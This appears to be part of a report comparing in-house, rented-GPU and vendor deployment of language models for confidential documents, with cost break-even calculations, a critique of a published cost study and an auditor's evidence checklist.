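The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model changes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, found that a newer version of Gemini did worse than the one before it. With an open-weight model, the hospital decides when to change versions, whereas a vendor may retire a version the hospital has tested.

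If the summaries are good only after fine-tuning, the hospital has fewer options. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users. The hospital can still fine-tune an open model in-house, but doing so puts patients' details into the weights.

### What the hospital would pay

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. The hospital's 400 million input and 60 million output tokens a month cost 400 × $0.10 + 60 × $0.50 = $70.

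The actual bill may be somewhat higher. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the same prices as Luna's, but says the model counts about 30% more tokens in the same text than its predecessor. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, adds that customers can't turn off the model's reasoning, which they pay for as output. With 30% more tokens and 700 tokens of reasoning per letter, the Haiku bill would be about $160. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 10% extra for some regional processing. Both also halve their prices for batches, but OpenAI's ZDR doesn't cover batches.

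For an in-house server, Pan and colleagues give a 2025 price of $30,000 for two A100 GPUs, which can run gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 220 tokens a second. Even if the server read letters as slowly as it wrote summaries, the work would take 581 of the month's 720 hours. The two GPUs use 0.8 kilowatts, so at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, running them all month costs $86. The rest of the server and its cooling would cost extra.

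Staff cost far more than power. Suppose the server takes up a quarter of the time of an employee who costs the hospital $10,000 a month. The running cost is then $2,586 a month. The time until the server has paid for itself is:

months to break even = purchase cost ÷ (monthly service bill − monthly running cost)

Against Luna, the denominator is $70 − $2,586 = −$2,516. It is negative because the server costs more to run than Luna charges, so the server would lose money even if it were free. This holds without staff costs too, because electricity for the two GPUs alone costs $16 a month more than Luna.

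The table compares the server with more expensive services. Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for Fable 5.2, from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the price of OpenAI's top model. The bills leave out reasoning tokens and ignore differences in how models count tokens.

| Service the server would replace | Price per million tokens, in / out | Hospital's monthly bill | Months to break even | Letters a month needed to break even in four years |
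|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $70 | Never | 9.2 million |
| GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,400 | Never | 459,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2,800 | 140 | 229,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $5,600 | 10 | 115,000 |

The figures in the last column hold only if one server and a quarter of one employee's time can handle the load, which would be impossible at 9.2 million letters. If the hospital had to hire even one full-time person to run the server, the server would never break even at the hospital's present volume, whichever service it replaced.

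The top row is the fair comparison. A server with two A100s can't run anything close to Fable 5.2, so the ten-month payback in the last row doesn't apply. In October, the best open models whose weights were already public scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index, below Haiku 5.5 at 36. On cost alone, the hospital should use the service.

Long break-even times also change sharply with token counts and prices. If Opus 5.5 counted 30% more tokens in the letters, the bill would rise to $3,640 and the break-even time would fall from 140 months to 28. Price cuts lengthen it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, which would have reduced the hospital's bill from about $760 to $152. GPT-6 Luna brought it down to $70 in September. A hospital that bought the server in June and ignored staff costs would have expected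 to break even in under four years, but at September's prices it would never do so.

### Why a published study favours in-house models

Pan and colleagues compared nine open models with five commercial ones and found break-even times from 0.3 to 69.3 months. They describe small models as paying for themselves within about three months. Four of their assumptions explain most of the difference from the hospital's result:

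- They count the GPUs and their electricity, but not the rest of the server or its staff. They name staffing and maintenance as work for a later study.
- They assume that the organisation uses the server's full capacity during working hours. A half-empty server costs the same to buy but replaces only half the service bill.
- Their formula has two output tokens for every input token, and output costs more. The hospital has nearly seven input tokens for every output token. At the GPT-5 prices they used, its average price per token would be about a third of theirs.
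- They use 2025 service prices. Their server with two A100s breaks even against GPT-5 after 31 months. If GPT-6 Luna's price replaces GPT-5's and everything else stays the same, it takes about 83 years.

The formula is still sound, and anyone can put in their own figures.

### The hospital group

The hospital's first priority is to protect the letters and summaries, mainly from criminals who break into its network or a supplier's. If an open model passes the doctors' test, the hospital should run it unchanged on its own server, reachable only from the hospital's network and connected to the internet only for updates. With the purchase spread over four years, this costs about $3,100 a month more than Luna, or 1.6 cents per letter. In return, no vendor holds a copy of the letters or can change its terms for keeping them.

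The argument against this choice is that the hospital would pay about 46 times Luna's price to avoid a copy that ZDR would mostly prevent anyway, and its busy staff would have another machine to keep secure. A hospital that already installs updates late should accept this argument and use a vendor with ZDR. Any other hospital can reasonably pay the 1.6 cents to avoid depending on a vendor's promise.

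The hospital should reconsider the decision if a critical security fix for the server ever goes uninstalled for more than a week. That would show that the quarter of an employee's time planned for the server isn't actually being spent on it.

If the open model fails the test, the hospital could still use a vendor's model in a controlled setting. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes how a group of five London hospitals tried GPT-4 inside its own secure data environment, using records from 52 hospital stays.

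### A company that rents GPUs for its own model

Suppose a start-up has trained a model to find faults in chip designs and sells access to it. The start-up can't afford its own GPUs, so it rents them from a cloud company. Its first priority is to protect the model's weights, followed by its customers' designs. The attacker it most needs to guard against is a rival or state-backed group with access to the cloud company's systems, perhaps through an employee.

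The start-up should use the open-weight test differently from the hospital. If a public model finds nearly as many faults as the start-up's own, the start-up's weights are worth less than the founders think, and expensive protection makes little sense. A lead that comes from private training data could last much longer than a lead in general ability, which open models may close within a few months.

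If the weights are worth protecting, the start-up should rent confidential virtual machines with protected GPUs and keep the decryption key on its own premises. The key should go only to approved software on known machines with current firmware. If the model stays loaded, protection usually slows it by less than 10%. With a GPU bill of $50,000 a month, a 10% slowdown would mean renting about $5,600 more capacity each month. The start-up also has to limit and monitor customers' queries, because a TEE doesn't stop a customer from distilling the model.

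This is worth an extra 11% on the bill because it forces a thief to tamper with the right server in person. The best argument against paying for it is that it can fail against the cloud company itself, whose staff could open the server and use a DDRop board to obtain the key.

The start-up should reopen the decision if researchers publish a way to forge attestation without opening the server, as they did with Mior, and the cloud company has not installed a fix. The start-up should stop releasing keys to the affected machines until the cloud company installs one.

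### A small firm without security staff

A twelve-person accountancy firm wants to summarise 2,000 client documents a month, each about as long as a hospital letter. Its first priority is protecting clients' tax and payroll records. The most likely attackers are criminals who scan the internet for badly protected systems or steal passwords.

Pan and colleagues suggest that small businesses using under 10 million tokens a month run a small model on a $2,000 graphics card, and say it can pay for itself in 0.3 to 3 months. But those times are for a card that processes around 100 million tokens a month. At 10 million tokens a month, with the paper's mix of input and output, GPT-5 would have cost $71 a month, so the card would take 28 months to pay for itself even with free electricity. The accountants would pay $14 a month for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so their card would take 12 years.

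The firm should use a large vendor's service under business terms, ask for zero data retention, require a second login step and ban personal chatbot accounts. Before sending spreadsheets to the vendor, it should also remove client names and account numbers, which takes no special software when they are in their own columns.

The strongest objection is that the vendor may refuse zero data retention (ZDR) to such a small customer and keep clients' tax records for 30 days, during which a court could order their disclosure or a thief could steal them. But a shared model server that nobody updates would probably be a greater risk.

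The firm should reconsider the decision if a client's contract forbids sending documents to an outside AI service. For that client, an accountant could run a small open model on a single laptop that accepts no requests from other machines, or write the summaries by hand.

### Evidence an auditor should ask for

A policy document shows only what somebody intended, so an auditor should ask for records of what happened. For a vendor, these include a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor tests whether the vendor's controls worked over several months.

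| Arrangement | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Any | A dated list of AI jobs, with the assets ranked and the main attacker named for each | One entry for "AI" |
| Any | Test results for the exact model version in use | Results from an earlier or uncompressed version |
| Any | A search of logs and backups for an invented client's surname | The surname turns up, or nobody has looked |
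| Vendor's service | The contract and ZDR approval, beside a list of the endpoints the software calls | Batches or uploaded files that ZDR doesn't cover |
| Vendor's service | The vendor's SOC 2 Type 2 report | It leaves out the AI service or ended over a year ago |
| Vendor's service | A log of every time a person opened retained data | The vendor won't share it |
| In-house server | A recent scan from outside the network | Any reply from the model server |
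| In-house server | The number of days each security fix took | The delays are growing |
| In-house server | Records of a restored backup and of an alarm that staff set off on purpose | No date, or nobody responded to the alarm |
| Rented TEE | The key-release policy and proof that it refused altered software | The policy checks only the type of hardware |
| Rented TEE | Recent attestation results, with firmware versions and the verifier's name | Old firmware, or a cloud company vouching for itself |
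| Rented TEE | A list of approved machines and of who may open them | The key can go to any genuine chip, anywhere |
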